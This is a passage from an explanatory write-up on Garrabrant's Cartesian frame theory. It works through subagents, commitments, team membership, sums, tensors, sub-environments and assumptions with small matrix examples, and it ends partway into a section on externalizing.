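For a commitment, Z has only one column, so no teammate affects the result. The driver who has ruled out the country road plays a game in which choosing "seaside" always results in "seaside" and choosing "highway" always results in "highway". Garrabrant notes that "precommitment" suggests a deliberate act at some moment, while the mathematics only involves deleting rows. A driver who can't use the country road because it has flooded would have the same matrix as one who has sworn not to use it.

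The covering definition gives the same answer for the match. One morphism sends "pass" to "through ball" and "shoot" to "long shot", and it reaches the two columns in which the teammate runs. Another sends "pass" to "back pass" and "shoot" to "long shot", and it reaches the two in which he stays. Each way the rest of the team might behave therefore corresponds to a morphism.

Garrabrant and colleagues mistakenly remark in an appendix that the covering definition is equivalent to having a single morphism whose h reaches all of E. The single-morphism condition holds for the committed driver, but it would exclude the football player, whom the definition is meant to include. In the football example, D has two columns, so one h can reach at most two of C's four columns, and merging C's two identical columns still leaves three.

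### The categorical definition, and why the three agree

The categorical definition, which Garrabrant chose for its elegance, uses only morphisms. It refers to the frame ⊥ = (W, {j}, ⋆), in which the agent's options are the worlds, the environment has a single option j, and w ⋆ j = w. The agent of ⊥ therefore picks the world, which in the umbrella example means deciding both the umbrella and the weather.

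C is a subagent of D, written C ◃ D, if every morphism φ from C to ⊥ factors through D, meaning that φ = φ₁ ∘ φ₀ for some morphisms φ₀ from C to D and φ₁ from D to ⊥.

This is equivalent to the covering definition because the morphisms from C to ⊥ correspond one-to-one with the columns of C. Such a morphism must send j to some e in E, and the morphism equation then forces g(a) = a · e, so each e determines exactly one morphism. Likewise, φ₁ corresponds to a column f of D. If φ₀ = (g, h), the composite φ₁ ∘ φ₀ sends j to h(f), so it equals the morphism for e exactly when h(f) = e, as the covering definition requires.

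A particular Z shows that the covering definition implies the currying definition. The rows of Z are the options in A, its columns are the morphisms (g, h) from C to D, and its entry for a and (g, h) is g(a). In D°(Z), the column for ((g, h), f) has the entries g(a) ⋆ f. These equal a · h(f), so the column is a copy of the column h(f) of C. By the covering definition, every column of C appears this way, so D°(Z) and C have the same rows and differ only in duplicate columns.

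This construction usually produces a larger Z than one would write by hand. In the football match there are eleven morphisms from C to D, including one that turns a pass into a long shot and a shot into a through ball. The opponents have two plans, so D°(Z) has 22 columns, but these are all copies of C's three distinct columns. The player's teammates in this Z are thus a mathematical convenience, and one cannot tell from a subagent relation how many teammates there are or what they can do.

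In the other direction, suppose C = D°(Z) for some Z. Each x in X gives a morphism from C to D that sends y to y ⋄ x and f to (x, f), so every column of C is the image of some f under one of these morphisms. If C is only equivalent to D°(Z), composing these morphisms with a morphism from C to D°(Z) gives, for each column e of C, a morphism whose map h on columns sends some f to e or to a duplicate of e. If h(f) is a duplicate, changing it to e preserves the morphism equation because the two columns have the same entries.

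### Chains of subagents

Every agent is a subagent of itself, because the identity morphism sends each column to itself. Equivalent frames are also subagents of each other. If C ≃ D, let Z have D's options as its rows and a single column whose entry in each row is that row's option. Then D°(Z) is D with relabelled columns, so it is equivalent to C.

The relation is also transitive, so if C₀ ◃ C₁ and C₁ ◃ C₂, then C₀ ◃ C₂.

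1. Since C₀ ◃ C₁, there is a column e₁ of C₁ and a morphism (g, h) from C₀ to C₁ with h(e₁) = e₀.
2. Since C₁ ◃ C₂, there is a column e₂ of C₂ and a morphism (g′, h′) from C₁ to C₂ with h′(e₂) = e₁.
3. The composite morphism from C₀ to C₂ sends e₂ to h(h′(e₂)) = h(e₁) = e₀, so it reaches the column.

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a corporation. If a personal assistant is a subagent of the sales department, which is a subagent of the corporation, then the assistant is also a subagent of the corporation. The assistant need not be a subagent of the finance department.

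Transitivity also lets one combine the two relationships that Garrabrant started with. A football player who has promised never to shoot is a subagent of her uncommitted self, who is a subagent of the team, so the player with the promise is a subagent of the team. This chain uses a single relation only because "subagent" covers both commitments and team membership. Transitivity also implies that replacing either frame with an equivalent one never changes whether C ◃ D, because equivalent frames are subagents of each other.

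### Cake and pie

Two frames C and D can be subagents of each other without being equivalent, although one would expect agents that are part of each other to be the same. In Garrabrant's example, a team made up of Alice and Bob has to choose between cake and pie. Treated as a single agent, the team has two options, and its environment has no effect on the outcome.

| **The team** | the only environment |
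|---|---|
| **cake** | cake |
| **pie** | pie |

Alice leads the team. She can choose cake, choose pie, or let Bob decide. In her own frame, Bob belongs to the environment.

| **Alice** | Bob would choose cake | Bob would choose pie |
|---|---|---|
| **cake** | cake | cake |
| **pie** | pie | pie |
| **delegate** | cake | pie |

Alice is a subagent of the team because morphisms from her frame to the team's reach both of her columns. The morphism for the case where Bob would choose cake sends Alice's "cake" and "delegate" to the team's "cake", and her "pie" to the team's "pie". It reaches her first column. The morphism for the case where Bob would choose pie sends "delegate" to "pie" instead, and it reaches her second column.

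The team is also a subagent of Alice (team ◃ Alice), because an agent after a commitment is a subagent of the agent before it. If Alice commits to making the decision herself, this deletes the "delegate" row and makes the two columns identical. Merging those columns gives the team's matrix.

The two frames are not equivalent, because neither has any duplicate rows or columns and one has three rows while the other has two. Garrabrant writes C ⋈ D when C and D are subagents of each other. This is a third way to count frames as alike, looser than both isomorphism and biextensional equivalence, and he considers it less natural than either.

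Garrabrant compares Alice's third row to a mixed strategy in game theory, in which a player chooses at random among her other strategies. Bob acts as a random bit that the environment cannot see, and "delegate" mixes "cake" and "pie" according to that bit. Garrabrant informally conjectures that two finite frames are mutual subagents exactly when something like adding and deleting mixed strategies for the agent can turn one frame into the other.

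The conjecture fails for infinite frames. His counterexample is an infinite matrix with three worlds, x, y and z. It can be pictured as an endless row of numbered boxes. The agent marks one box with an x or a y, and the environment opens one box or none. If the environment opens the marked box, the world is the letter on it. Otherwise, the world is z.

Suppose the agent gives up marking box 1 with an x. The new frame is not equivalent to the original, because opening box 1 can reveal a y but never an x, which is true of no column in the original. Now suppose the agent also gives up marking box 1 with a y. Opening box 1 then has the same result as opening none, so those two columns merge, and renumbering the remaining boxes restores the original frame. Each frame can therefore be reached from the other by a commitment, so the original frame and the one missing only the x in box 1 are mutual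 subagents. The missing row was not a mixture of the others, since no other row puts an x in box 1.

Garrabrant knew of no substantially different examples, but he had no simple description of when two frames are mutual subagents. C ◃ D does not mean that C is smaller than D. One commenter on his post wished the symbol ◃ had a line under it, like ≤, so that it would not look like a strict relation.

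### The largest and smallest agents

Every agent is a subagent of the agent of ⊥, which picks the world directly. For each column e of a frame C, sending a to a · e and j to e gives a morphism from C to ⊥. Calling an agent a subagent is therefore informative only when one names the superagent.

Let ⊥ₛ be the restricted version of ⊥ in which the agent picks any world in a set S and the environment has one option. Then C ◃ ⊥ₛ exactly when every world in C's matrix is in S. If they all are, the same morphisms work. If some world lies outside S, C cannot be a subagent of ⊥ₛ, because every world in a subagent's matrix must also appear in the superagent's.

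An agent that decides nothing can also be a subagent. In the umbrella example, the powerless bystander is a subagent of the person who decides whether to take the umbrella. In the game Z between them, the bystander has a single row, and the rest of the "team" chooses whether to take the umbrella.

| **The bystander's game, Z** | the rest chooses to take it | the rest chooses to leave it |
|---|---|---|
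| **the only option** | umbrella | no umbrella |

In a reply to a commenter, Garrabrant gives a general test for whether 1ₛ ◃ C, where 1ₛ is the bystander whose environment picks any world in S. The bystander is a subagent of C exactly when the rows of C that are entirely inside S together contain every world in S. For example, if S = {a, b, c, d} and C has the rows (a, b, a), (c, d, d) and (e, f, a), the first two rows are inside S and together contain all four worlds, so the bystander is a subagent. If C instead has the rows (a, a, a), (b, b, c), (c, d, f) and (b, f, a), only the first two are inside S, and neither contains d, so the bystander is not a subagent, even though C's agent can ensure S.

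A subagent therefore need not influence its superagent. The definition requires that any influence the subagent has on the world pass through the superagent's choice, and a bystander with no influence satisfies this. A subagent can also observe more than its superagent. In the technical sense, the bystander observes every property, while the person with the umbrella observes only the trivial ones.

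### Subagents at different levels of detail

If C ◃ D in a detailed description of the world, the same is true in every coarser one. Let p map the detailed worlds W to coarser worlds V. Applying p to both sides of the morphism equation gives

p(a · h(f)) = p(g(a) ⋆ f).

Coarsening leaves the sets of options unchanged, so the same pair (g, h) is a morphism between the coarser frames. It still sends f to e, so the morphisms still reach every column they reached before.

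The converse fails, and an extension of the cake-and-pie example illustrates this. Suppose the worlds also record who made the decision.

| **Alice, in more detail** | Bob would choose cake | Bob would choose pie |
|---|---|---|
| **cake** | cake, by Alice | cake, by Alice |
| **pie** | pie, by Alice | pie, by Alice |
| **delegate** | cake, by Bob | pie, by Bob |

The team, treated as one agent, can now choose any of these four worlds. Alice is still a subagent of the team, but the team is no longer a subagent of Alice. A morphism from the team to Alice would have to match the team's option "pie, by Bob" with a row of hers that gives this world in both columns, and she has no such row. If we then ignore who decided, the team's four options reduce to two, and the team is again a subagent of Alice.

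If a description has only one world, any two agents are subagents of each other, provided each has at least one option and one environment, because their matrices all collapse to a single cell. A claim that one agent is a subagent of another is therefore stronger when the description is more detailed, and a denial is stronger when it is coarser. For example, if a department is not a subagent of a company in a description that records only the company's annual profit, adding detail will not make it one.

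### Is this the right definition?

A commenter with a background in category theory asked Garrabrant how his definition compares with that field's standard notion of a part, the subobject. A subobject of D is an equivalence class of monomorphisms into D, which are morphisms that behave like one-to-one functions. According to the comment, the monomorphisms between Cartesian frames are the morphisms (g, h) in which g sends different options to different options and h reaches every column of C. A single such morphism satisfies the covering definition, so every subobject is a subagent, but not every subagent is a subobject.

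The stricter notion has the advantage of ruling out cases like cake and pie. The commenter found that finite frames that are subobjects of each other are isomorphic, although infinite frames still cause problems. But the stricter notion captures only half of what Garrabrant wanted. It fits an agent that has given up some options and may no longer be able to tell some environments apart. It excludes the football player, because no single morphism reaches all her columns. The commenter acknowledged that Garrabrant might have avoided the stricter notion deliberately, since he wrote of subagents, not "subframes".

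Defining subagents as subobjects also distinguishes between frames that the rest of the theory treats as the same. The frame with a red and a blue umbrella is equivalent to the original umbrella frame but is not a subobject of it, because no one-to-one function maps three rows to two. Merging duplicate rows first would fix this, but the definition would still exclude the football player.

Rohin Shah had a different complaint. He found the general definition of a subagent "sufficiently unintuitive" that he left it out of his summary and described only teams and commitments, the two special cases that *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* separates. Garrabrant admits that the connection between the categorical definition and subagents is not obvious at first glance. Shah judges foundational theories partly by whether he can explain their key results without difficult mathematics, and he still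 thought the sequence did well on this test overall.

The currying definition answers much of this complaint, since it is easy to picture a game that settles what the team does. It is harder to tell whether teams and commitments are one concept. A short definition in category theory is weak evidence that they are, because its length depends on which notions the mathematics already includes. The cake and pie example is better evidence. Alice is part of the team because she is one of its members, and the team is part of Alice because it is what she becomes after a commitment. Someone who used separate words for the two relationships would still have to explain why they can connect the same two agents in opposite directions.

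The definition also holds trivially in some cases. The frame ⊤, which has one agent option and no environment options, has no columns to cover, so it is a subagent of every frame, including frames to which it has no morphism. The frame with no agent options and no environment options is also a subagent of every frame. These two frames are therefore subagents of each other, but they are not equivalent, because only ⊤ has an agent option.

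These cases cause few problems in applications. A frame with no environment options has no entries in its matrix and so describes no possible world. Anyone who models a real agent can require at least one column, and every subagent then has a morphism to its superagent and inherits the superagent's limits on what it can control. Garrabrant keeps the empty frames because they have a role in the algebra. One of them, ⊤, is a terminal object, meaning that every frame has exactly one morphism to it. As a result, general statements about subagents sometimes need the condition that the environment is nonempty, as does the theorem that no property is both controllable and observable.

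## Two kinds of subagent: the committed agent and the team member

A driver who gives up a road and a football player on a team are both subagents, but of different kinds. The driver's commitment deletes rows from the larger agent's matrix and keeps all the columns. The player's matrix still contains every possible outcome of the match, but her teammates' actions are now part of her environment. Garrabrant calls the driver an additive subagent of her earlier self and the player a multiplicative subagent of the team. Garrabrant and colleagues explain the names by how one recovers the larger agent. For the driver, one adds the missing options. For the team, each option combines one option from each member, so the numbers of options multiply.

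### Committing

In Cartesian frame theory, to commit is to delete rows. If D = (B, F, ⋆) and A is a subset of B, then committing to A gives the frame with options A, environment F and the same entries as before. The definition of an additive subagent also allows for duplicate rows and columns. C is an additive subagent of D, written C ◃+ D, if there are sets X, Y and Z, with X a subset of Y, and a function f from Y × Z to W such that

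C ≃ (X, Z, f) and D ≃ (Y, Z, f).

For the driver, Y contains the three roads, X contains the seaside road and the highway, and Z contains the three kinds of weather. Both versions of her face the same weather, and a road leads to the same world whichever version takes it.

Deleting rows can make columns identical, and these columns then merge. If the driver instead commits to taking the country road, her only remaining row is 6, 6, 6, and her frame collapses to a single cell. It still rains on some days, but the rain no longer affects her outcome.

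Every row of a committed agent is a complete row of the larger agent, so any option the agent keeps still ensures whatever it ensured before the commitment. This is also why the single-morphism condition fits committed agents, though it was too strict for subagents in general because it excluded the football player. C is an additive subagent of D exactly when a single morphism from C to D reaches every column of C, or a duplicate of that column.

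An agent can also commit to a property of the world. *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a list of the definitions in Garrabrant's sequence, defines committing to a property S as keeping only the rows that lie entirely inside S. A companion operation deletes those rows and keeps the rest. In the original umbrella matrix, committing to "there is an umbrella" leaves the row "umbrella", and the companion operation leaves the row "no umbrella". If the person can see the weather, the commitment still leaves one row, but the companion operation leaves "no umbrella" and the two conditional policies. Deleting the rows that guarantee an umbrella is therefore a weaker commitment than promising never to carry one.

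### Putting a committed agent back together

Suppose we have the driver with two roads and the driver with only the third, and we want the driver with all three. The natural operation is the sum. For C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆), it is

C ⊕ D = (A ⊔ B, E × F, ⋄).

A ⊔ B contains the options of both agents, counted separately even if some are the same. An environment option is a pair (e, f). If the agent picks a from A, the world is a · e, and if it picks b from B, the world is b ⋆ f.

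The sum can have more environment options than we want. Garrabrant (2020) shows this in *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors* with the prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The worlds are Alice's utilities.

| **Alice** | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **defect** | 3 | 1 |

The top row alone represents Alice after she commits to cooperating, and the bottom row alone represents her after she commits to defecting. Each has two columns, so their sum has four.

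| **The sum** | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The last two columns appear because the sum lets Bob respond differently to the two committed versions of Alice. Garrabrant calls these environments spurious because Bob cannot do this without seeing her choice. If Bob did see her choice, all four columns would belong in the frame. We cannot tell from the two rows alone whether he sees it.

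Garrabrant therefore defines a sub-sum, which keeps all the rows of the sum but may omit some columns. Deleting D's rows from a sub-sum must leave a frame equivalent to C, and deleting C's rows must leave one equivalent to D. In the prisoner's dilemma, the top row must therefore still contain both 2 and 0, and the bottom row both 3 and 1. Seven of the 16 possible sets of columns meet these conditions, including those of the original game and the full sum.

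A third sub-sum keeps only the columns in which Bob copies Alice or does the opposite. Defecting is better for Alice in both columns of the original game, but in this sub-sum cooperating is better if Bob copies her. The two committed versions of Alice are the same in both games, so they do not determine whether she should always defect.

The column in which Bob copies Alice is not a sub-sum on its own. If Bob always copies her, an Alice who commits to cooperating is certain to get 2, whereas the committed Alice we started with might get 0.

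C′ is a brother to C in D if some sub-sum of C and C′ is equivalent to D, and C is an additive subagent of D exactly when it has a brother in D. In the original umbrella matrix, which has only two rows, the brother of a person who has committed to carrying an umbrella is the version of them that committed to leaving it at home. If the person can see the weather, a brother of the always-umbrella version must supply the two policies that depend on the weather as well as the policy of never carrying an umbrella.

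An agent can have several brothers, because a brother may repeat options the agent already has. D itself is always a brother to C in D, since adding C's rows to D's only creates duplicates.

For the driver, the ordinary sum already gives the right answer. The version of her with only the country road has a single column after merging, so the sum has only the three columns of the two-road frame. Spurious environments can arise only if the outcome is uncertain for both brothers.

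### The team member

C is a multiplicative subagent of D, written C ◃× D, if there are sets X, Y and Z and a function f from X × Y × Z to W such that

C ≃ (X, Y × Z, f) and D ≃ (X × Y, Z, f).

The member chooses from X, the rest of the team chooses from Y, and Z represents the world outside the team. Any combination of elements from X, Y and Z leads to the same outcome in both frames. The frames differ only in whether Y belongs to the agent or to the environment.

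In the football match, X contains "pass" and "shoot", Y contains "teammate runs" and "teammate stays", and Z contains the opponents' two plans. The team then has four combinations, but the two with "shoot" both lead to a long shot. Merging their rows gives the team's original three options: through ball, back pass and long shot.

Garrabrant says that an additive subagent has fewer options, while a multiplicative subagent has less refined options. The football player's "pass" is less refined than any of the team's options because it leaves open whether the ball will be a through ball or a back pass. She may therefore be unable to ensure an outcome that the team can ensure, even though every outcome is still possible. Exactly the same worlds appear in both matrices because both list the values of the same function f.

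A team member may also have no influence at all: the powerless bystander is a multiplicative subagent of the person with the umbrella.

### The tensor

Combining two members into a team requires an operation that lets a single agent choose for both. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020) defines this operation, the tensor, and illustrates it informally with an AI supervisor that controls a mining robot and a drilling robot at the same time. *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors*, the next post in Garrabrant's sequence, builds on this work.

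Let Alice's frame be C = (A, E, ·) and Bob's be D = (B, F, ⋆). The team's options are the pairs in A × B. Its environment is harder to define, because E includes Bob's behaviour and F includes Alice's, and the team now decides both. What remains must turn each of Bob's options into a complete environment for Alice, which requires a function h from B to E. It must also turn each of Alice's options into a complete environment for Bob, which requires a function g from A to F. Since there is only one world, the two views have to agree on it:

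a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a) for every a in A and every b in B.

This is the equation for a morphism from C to D*, the dual of Bob's frame. The tensor is therefore

C ⊗ D = (A × B, hom(C, D*), ⋄),

where hom(C, D*) is the set of all morphisms from C to D*, and (a, b) ⋄ (g, h) is the world on which both sides of the equation agree.

### The button game

Two players each have a button, and pressing either one destroys the Earth. From each player's point of view, the other player is part of the environment, so the Earth is destroyed if either the player or the environment presses a button.

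| **One player** | someone else presses | nobody else presses |
|---|---|---|
| **press** | destroyed | destroyed |
| **do not press** | destroyed | safe |

Each player can ensure that the Earth is destroyed, but neither can ensure that it is safe. The tensor of the two players differs from what one would expect, which is four options and a single environment in which the Earth is safe only if neither presses. To work it out, one has to find every pair (g, h), where g takes the first player's choice to an environment for the second, and h takes the second player's choice to an environment for the first. There are four possible functions for each, so there are 16 pairs to consider.

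1. Suppose the first player presses and the second does not. The first player's frame gives "destroyed". The second player's frame agrees only if someone else presses, so g must send "press" to "someone else presses".
2. By the same argument with the players swapped, h must also send "press" to "someone else presses".
3. If both press, both frames give "destroyed" in any case, which adds no new condition.
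4. If neither presses, the frames agree on "safe" if g and h both send "do not press" to "nobody else presses". They agree on "destroyed" if both send it to "someone else presses". If g and h differ, the frames disagree.

Two of the 16 pairs are therefore morphisms, and the tensor has two columns.

| **The tensor** | nobody else presses | a third party presses |
|---|---|---|
| **both press** | destroyed | destroyed |
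| **only the first player presses** | destroyed | destroyed |
| **only the second player presses** | destroyed | destroyed |
| **neither presses** | safe | destroyed |

The game has no third party, so the second column is spurious. But the players' matrices refer only to "someone else", so they would look the same if there were a third button. The tensor includes every environment consistent with both matrices.

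A sub-tensor may omit some of these columns, provided that it preserves each member's own frame up to equivalence. Formally, it is a frame (A × B, X, ⋄) whose environment X is a subset of hom(C, D*). Moving Bob's choice into the environment must give a frame equivalent to C, and moving Alice's must give one equivalent to D. The tensor in the button game has two columns, so there are four subsets to check. The first column must stay because it is the only one containing "safe", which appears in the players' matrices. The second column is optional. If it stays, each player's frame gains two columns in which the Earth is destroyed whatever that player does, but these duplicate an existing column.

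There are thus two sub-tensors, which differ in what the team can do. In the one without the third party, the players together control whether the Earth survives. In the one with the third party, they can still ensure that the Earth is destroyed, but they can no longer ensure that it is safe. A description of each member alone, even one that is complete in the theory's terms, therefore doesn't determine whether the team has any control.

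Each player is a sister to the other in both of these teams. C′ is a sister to C in D if some sub-tensor of C and C′ is equivalent to D. For example, the rest of a football team is a sister to any one of its players. Brothers are defined the same way, with sub-sums in place of sub-tensors. C is a multiplicative subagent of D exactly when it has a sister in D.

### Recording who pressed

The ambiguity in the button game comes from the choice of worlds. Suppose that W records who pressed in the two-player game, so that there are four worlds: both, only the first, only the second, and neither. The first player's matrix becomes

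| **First player** | second presses | second does not press |
|---|---|---|
| **press** | both | only the first |
| **do not press** | only the second | neither |

and the second player's matrix is the same with the names swapped. Now try the morphism that produced the spurious column. If neither player presses, that morphism still puts each of them in an environment where someone else has. The first player's frame then gives the world "only the second", and the second player's frame gives "only the first". These worlds used to be the same, since the Earth is destroyed in both, but now they differ and the morphism fails. The other morphism still works, so the tensor has a single column with the four worlds in it. Ignoring who pressed then gives back the expected two-player team.

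If a third party does exist, recording their choice as well keeps both columns. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* shows this with a vote that has the same structure. Jack, Kate and Luke each vote for or against having a party, and the eight worlds list who voted for it. Jack's and Kate's frames each have two rows and four columns. Of the 256 pairs of functions between them, two are morphisms, and the columns of the frames' tensor correspond to Luke's two possible votes. This tensor is Luke's frame transposed, because Jack and Kate together make up Luke's whole environment.

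Suppose the majority decides, and we coarsen the worlds to record only whether there is a party. The team of Jack and Kate still has two columns, one for each of Luke's votes. But if we coarsen their separate frames first and then take the tensor, we get six columns after merging duplicates.

| | never a party | only if both vote for it | Kate's vote decides | Jack's vote decides | if at least one votes for it | always a party |
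|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **both vote for** | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **only Jack votes for** | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| **only Kate votes for** | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| **neither votes for** | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Under majority rule, only the second and fifth columns can occur. All six can occur under a different voting scheme, in which a coin toss settles whether the majority decides or one of the three becomes dictator. At this level of detail, Jack's and Kate's individual frames are the same under both schemes. Under majority rule, Jack and Kate can ensure a party by both voting for it, but the six-column tensor contains an environment in which there is no party whatever they do.

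Coarsening can only add columns to a tensor, because the functions g and h must agree on the world, and this condition is easier to meet when there are fewer worlds to distinguish. But the environment options of a sum are all the pairs in E × F, with no condition about worlds, so coarsening two frames and then adding them gives the same result as adding them and then coarsening the sum.

### Agents that overlap

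The tensor also fails if two agents control the same decision. Suppose C's agent can ensure a property S and D's agent can prevent it. A morphism from C to D* would have to produce a world that is inside S according to one frame and outside it according to the other, so no morphism exists and the tensor has no columns. The tensor of an agent with itself also has no columns if the agent controls anything. For example, the person with the umbrella cannot form a team with themselves, because one copy could take the umbrella while the other left it at home.

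In such a case there is no sub-tensor either, since no choice of columns from an empty set can restore the members' own frames. Two brothers can always form a sum, and if both have nonempty environments, the sum is also a sub-sum. The agent picks an option from one brother or the other, while sisters act together and so have to make compatible choices.

### The link between the smaller agent and the larger one

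The currying definition of a subagent uses a frame whose "worlds" are the options of D's agent. Call this linking frame M. It describes the game that settles what D does, and the two kinds of subagent correspond to two conditions on it:

- C ◃+ D if C ≃ D°(M) for some M with exactly one environment option.
- C ◃× D if C ≃ D°(M) for some M in which every option of D's agent appears.

If M has one column, each of C's options fully determines what D does, and the entries of that column are the options that remain after the commitment. If M has several columns, C's option may only narrow down what D does, and the column determines the rest. In the football match, the columns of M are the teammate's two behaviours, and the entries include all three of the team's options.

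The second condition agrees with the definition that uses X, Y and Z. Let X be the rows of M, Y its columns and Z the environment of D. Each pair in X × Y determines an option of D, and every option comes from at least one pair, so the frame with options X × Y is D with some rows repeated.

When M satisfies both conditions, it has one column that contains all of D's options, so C and D are equivalent. When M satisfies neither, C is a subagent of D through a mixture of commitment and membership.

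### The first decomposition theorem

Every subagent is a team member of a committed version of the larger agent. In symbols, C₀ ◃ C₁ if and only if there is a frame C₂ with

C₀ ◃× C₂ ◃+ C₁.

The proof that Garrabrant and colleagues give builds C₂ from the linking frame.

1. Since C₀ ◃ C₁, there is a frame M over the options of C₁ such that C₀ ≃ C₁°(M).
2. Let C₂ be C₁ with every row deleted whose option does not appear in M. Deleting rows is a commitment, so C₂ ◃+ C₁.
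3. Every entry of M is still an option of C₂, and C₂ has the same environment as C₁. Looking up the entries of M in C₂ therefore gives the same frame as before, so C₀ ≃ C₂°(M).
4. Every option of C₂ appears in M, so C₀ ◃× C₂.

Conversely, C₀ ◃× C₂ ◃+ C₁ implies C₀ ◃ C₁, because additive and multiplicative subagents are both subagents and the subagent relation is transitive.

Garrabrant illustrates the theorem with a group of children, including Alice, who are deciding whether to play baseball or football against another group. If they choose football, the group becomes a football team, which is an additive subagent of the undecided group because the baseball options are gone. Alice the football player is a multiplicative subagent of that team. She needs a different frame from Alice the baseball player because their options and environments differ.

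Getting from the undecided group to Alice the football player takes both an additive step, committing the group to football, and a multiplicative step, picking out one member of the team. Alice is not a multiplicative subagent of the group, because a team member's matrix contains every world in the team's matrix, and hers contains no world in which the children play baseball. She is not an additive subagent either, because each of her rows leaves open what her teammates will do, while each of the group's rows settles it.

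The two steps can also come in the opposite order, provided that C₀ has at least one column. Suppose we give C₀'s agent one extra option for each option of C₁. When the agent takes an extra option, it overrules its teammates and settles everything itself. Every option of C₁ now appears in the linking frame, so this stronger agent is a multiplicative subagent of C₁. If it commits to never overruling anyone, the result is C₀. In the children's example, the stronger agent would be an Alice who could dictate the sport and every move in the game.

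Such an Alice doesn't have to exist, so the intermediate frame in a decomposition can be a mathematical convenience. Garrabrant accepts that splitting a subagent relation into a commitment and a team will sometimes feel less natural than it does for the children.

### One name or two?

The theorem gives some support to Garrabrant's claim that commitment and team membership are primarily one concept. It shows that the short categorical definition covers these two relationships, their combinations, and nothing else. One step of each is always enough to relate the smaller agent to the larger one, however many intermediate agents lie between them. General results about subagents therefore apply to both kinds without separate proofs. For example, a subagent with a nonempty environment controls nothing that its superagent does not.

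But someone who thinks that "subagent" combines two different ideas would also expect the general relation to split into two parts. The split makes the cake and pie example, in which Alice and her team are subagents of each other, less strange. Alice is a multiplicative subagent of the team because she and Bob can together produce either of the team's options. She is not an additive subagent, because her "delegate" row gives cake in one column and pie in another, and the team has no such row. The team is an additive subagent of Alice because it is what she becomes when she gives up delegating. It is not a multiplicative subagent, because its result never depends on its environment. Any larger agent with such a member would also have only options with fixed results, whereas the result of "delegate" depends on Bob.

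So neither relation holds in both directions here. If two finite frames C and D are additive subagents of each other, neither can have fewer distinct rows than the other, so they are equivalent.

The difference matters most for which outcomes are still possible. A commitment can remove a world. When the driver gives up the seaside road, she can no longer arrive late without a view. Passing a decision to a teammate never removes a world, because the member's matrix contains exactly the same worlds as the team's. If a football player cannot shoot, her teammate may still be able to. Knowing that C is a subagent of D is therefore not enough to determine whether an outcome is still possible; we also need to know which kind of subagent C is.

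The same two ideas appear in philosophers' and economists' work on self-control. According to *Team reasoning, framing, and self-control*, decision theory explains weakness of will as a conflict between the short-lived agents that make up a person over time. On that view, the present self can achieve self-control only by changing its future selves' incentives or options. The paper proposes that these selves can also act as a team, so that each can ask what the person over time should do.

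In the language of frames, removing a future self's choices is a commitment, while a self that belongs to the person over time is a team member. Both descriptions can apply to the same person, which is a reason to have one word, "subagent", for both. But a person who relies on commitment has to remove the tempting option, while a person who reasons as a team can leave it available and not choose it.

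## Sub-environments and moving the line between agent and environment

A commitment shrinks the agent, and describing one football player instead of her team moves the rest of the team into the environment. Every frame has a dual in which agent and environment swap roles, so one can also shrink the environment or move part of it into the agent. These four operations produce new frames with a different line between agent and environment.

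### Sub-environments

C is a sub-environment of D, written C ◃* D, if D* is a subagent of C*. Taking the dual swaps agent and environment, so this means that D's environment is a subagent of C's environment. D's environment affects the world only by helping to determine what C's environment does.

The direction is easy to get wrong, because the "sub-environment" C is the frame with the larger environment. For example, suppose the driver who can choose the seaside road or the highway moves somewhere it never rains. If we treat the weather as an agent, the new weather is the old weather after a commitment never to rain, so it is a subagent of the old weather. The old frame is therefore a sub-environment of the new one, even though the old frame has more kinds of weather.

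As before, the old driver is not a subagent of the new one, nor is the new driver a subagent of the old one. A morphism from the new frame to the old one can reach the sunny column only if it sends the seaside road to itself. It must then match the 1 for the seaside road in the rain with a 1 in the new frame, which has none. The subagent relation therefore misses a change that leaves the driver better off, but the sub-environment relation captures it.

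C ◃ D also implies that every world in C's matrix appears in D's, whereas C ◃* D implies that every world in D's matrix appears in C's.

### Assuming

To assume something is to delete columns. If C = (A, E, ·) and F is a subset of E, then assuming F gives the frame with options A, environment F and the same entries as before. On the dual, this is a commitment: the environment gives up some of its options. As Garrabrant and colleagues state it, C is an additive sub-environment of the frame that results from assuming F. In symbols,

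C ◃+* Assume(C),

where C ◃+* D means that D* is an additive subagent of C*. Garrabrant's original post had this relation the wrong way round until a reader pointed it out.

Assuming that no meteor strikes resolves the odd result about the meteor. The person who can see the weather controls nothing if a meteor may strike before they are born, because every row of their matrix then contains the world m. Deleting the meteor column leaves the four rows with entries only for rain and sun, so the person again controls whether they have an umbrella and whether it matches the weather. W still contains m, so there are still 32 properties, and the person now controls eight of them. These are the four they controlled before we added the meteor, each with or without m. Including m makes no difference because it no longer appears in the matrix.

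This control is conditional. Deleting the column doesn't make a meteor less likely or give the person new options. The new frame supports the claim "if there is no meteor, the person controls the umbrella", which most people would have accepted already.

One can also assume a property S of the world, which means keeping only the columns that lie entirely inside S. If the agent has any influence over S, this can remove more columns than expected. In the original umbrella matrix, assuming "there is an umbrella or the sun shines" keeps the sun column, since both of its worlds satisfy the property, but removes the rain column, because the person could leave the umbrella at home. The assumption therefore amounts to assuming that the sun shines. Assuming "there is an umbrella" removes both columns, and the frame no longer describes any possible world. Ruling out things the agent might do requires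 a commitment instead.

A companion operation deletes only the columns that lie entirely inside S. It deletes the meteor column if S is {m}, but it deletes neither column of the original umbrella matrix if S is "there is an umbrella".

Garrabrant also describes assumptions using the tensor, the operation that combines two agents into a team. Assuming S gives the same frame as combining C's agent with a powerless bystander whose environment can pick any world in S and no other. The bystander adds no options, but the tensor keeps only environments on which both frames agree, and the bystander's frame contains no world outside S. Garrabrant thinks of the bystander as holding a promise that S will be true, and of the assumption as the agent joined with that promise.

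### Externalizing: Alice's dinner

Externalizing moves one of the agent's choices into the environment, so the environment determines it instead of the agent. This keeps every possible world, whereas committing and assuming both remove possibilities.

1. Sort the agent's options into groups. Call the set of groups B.
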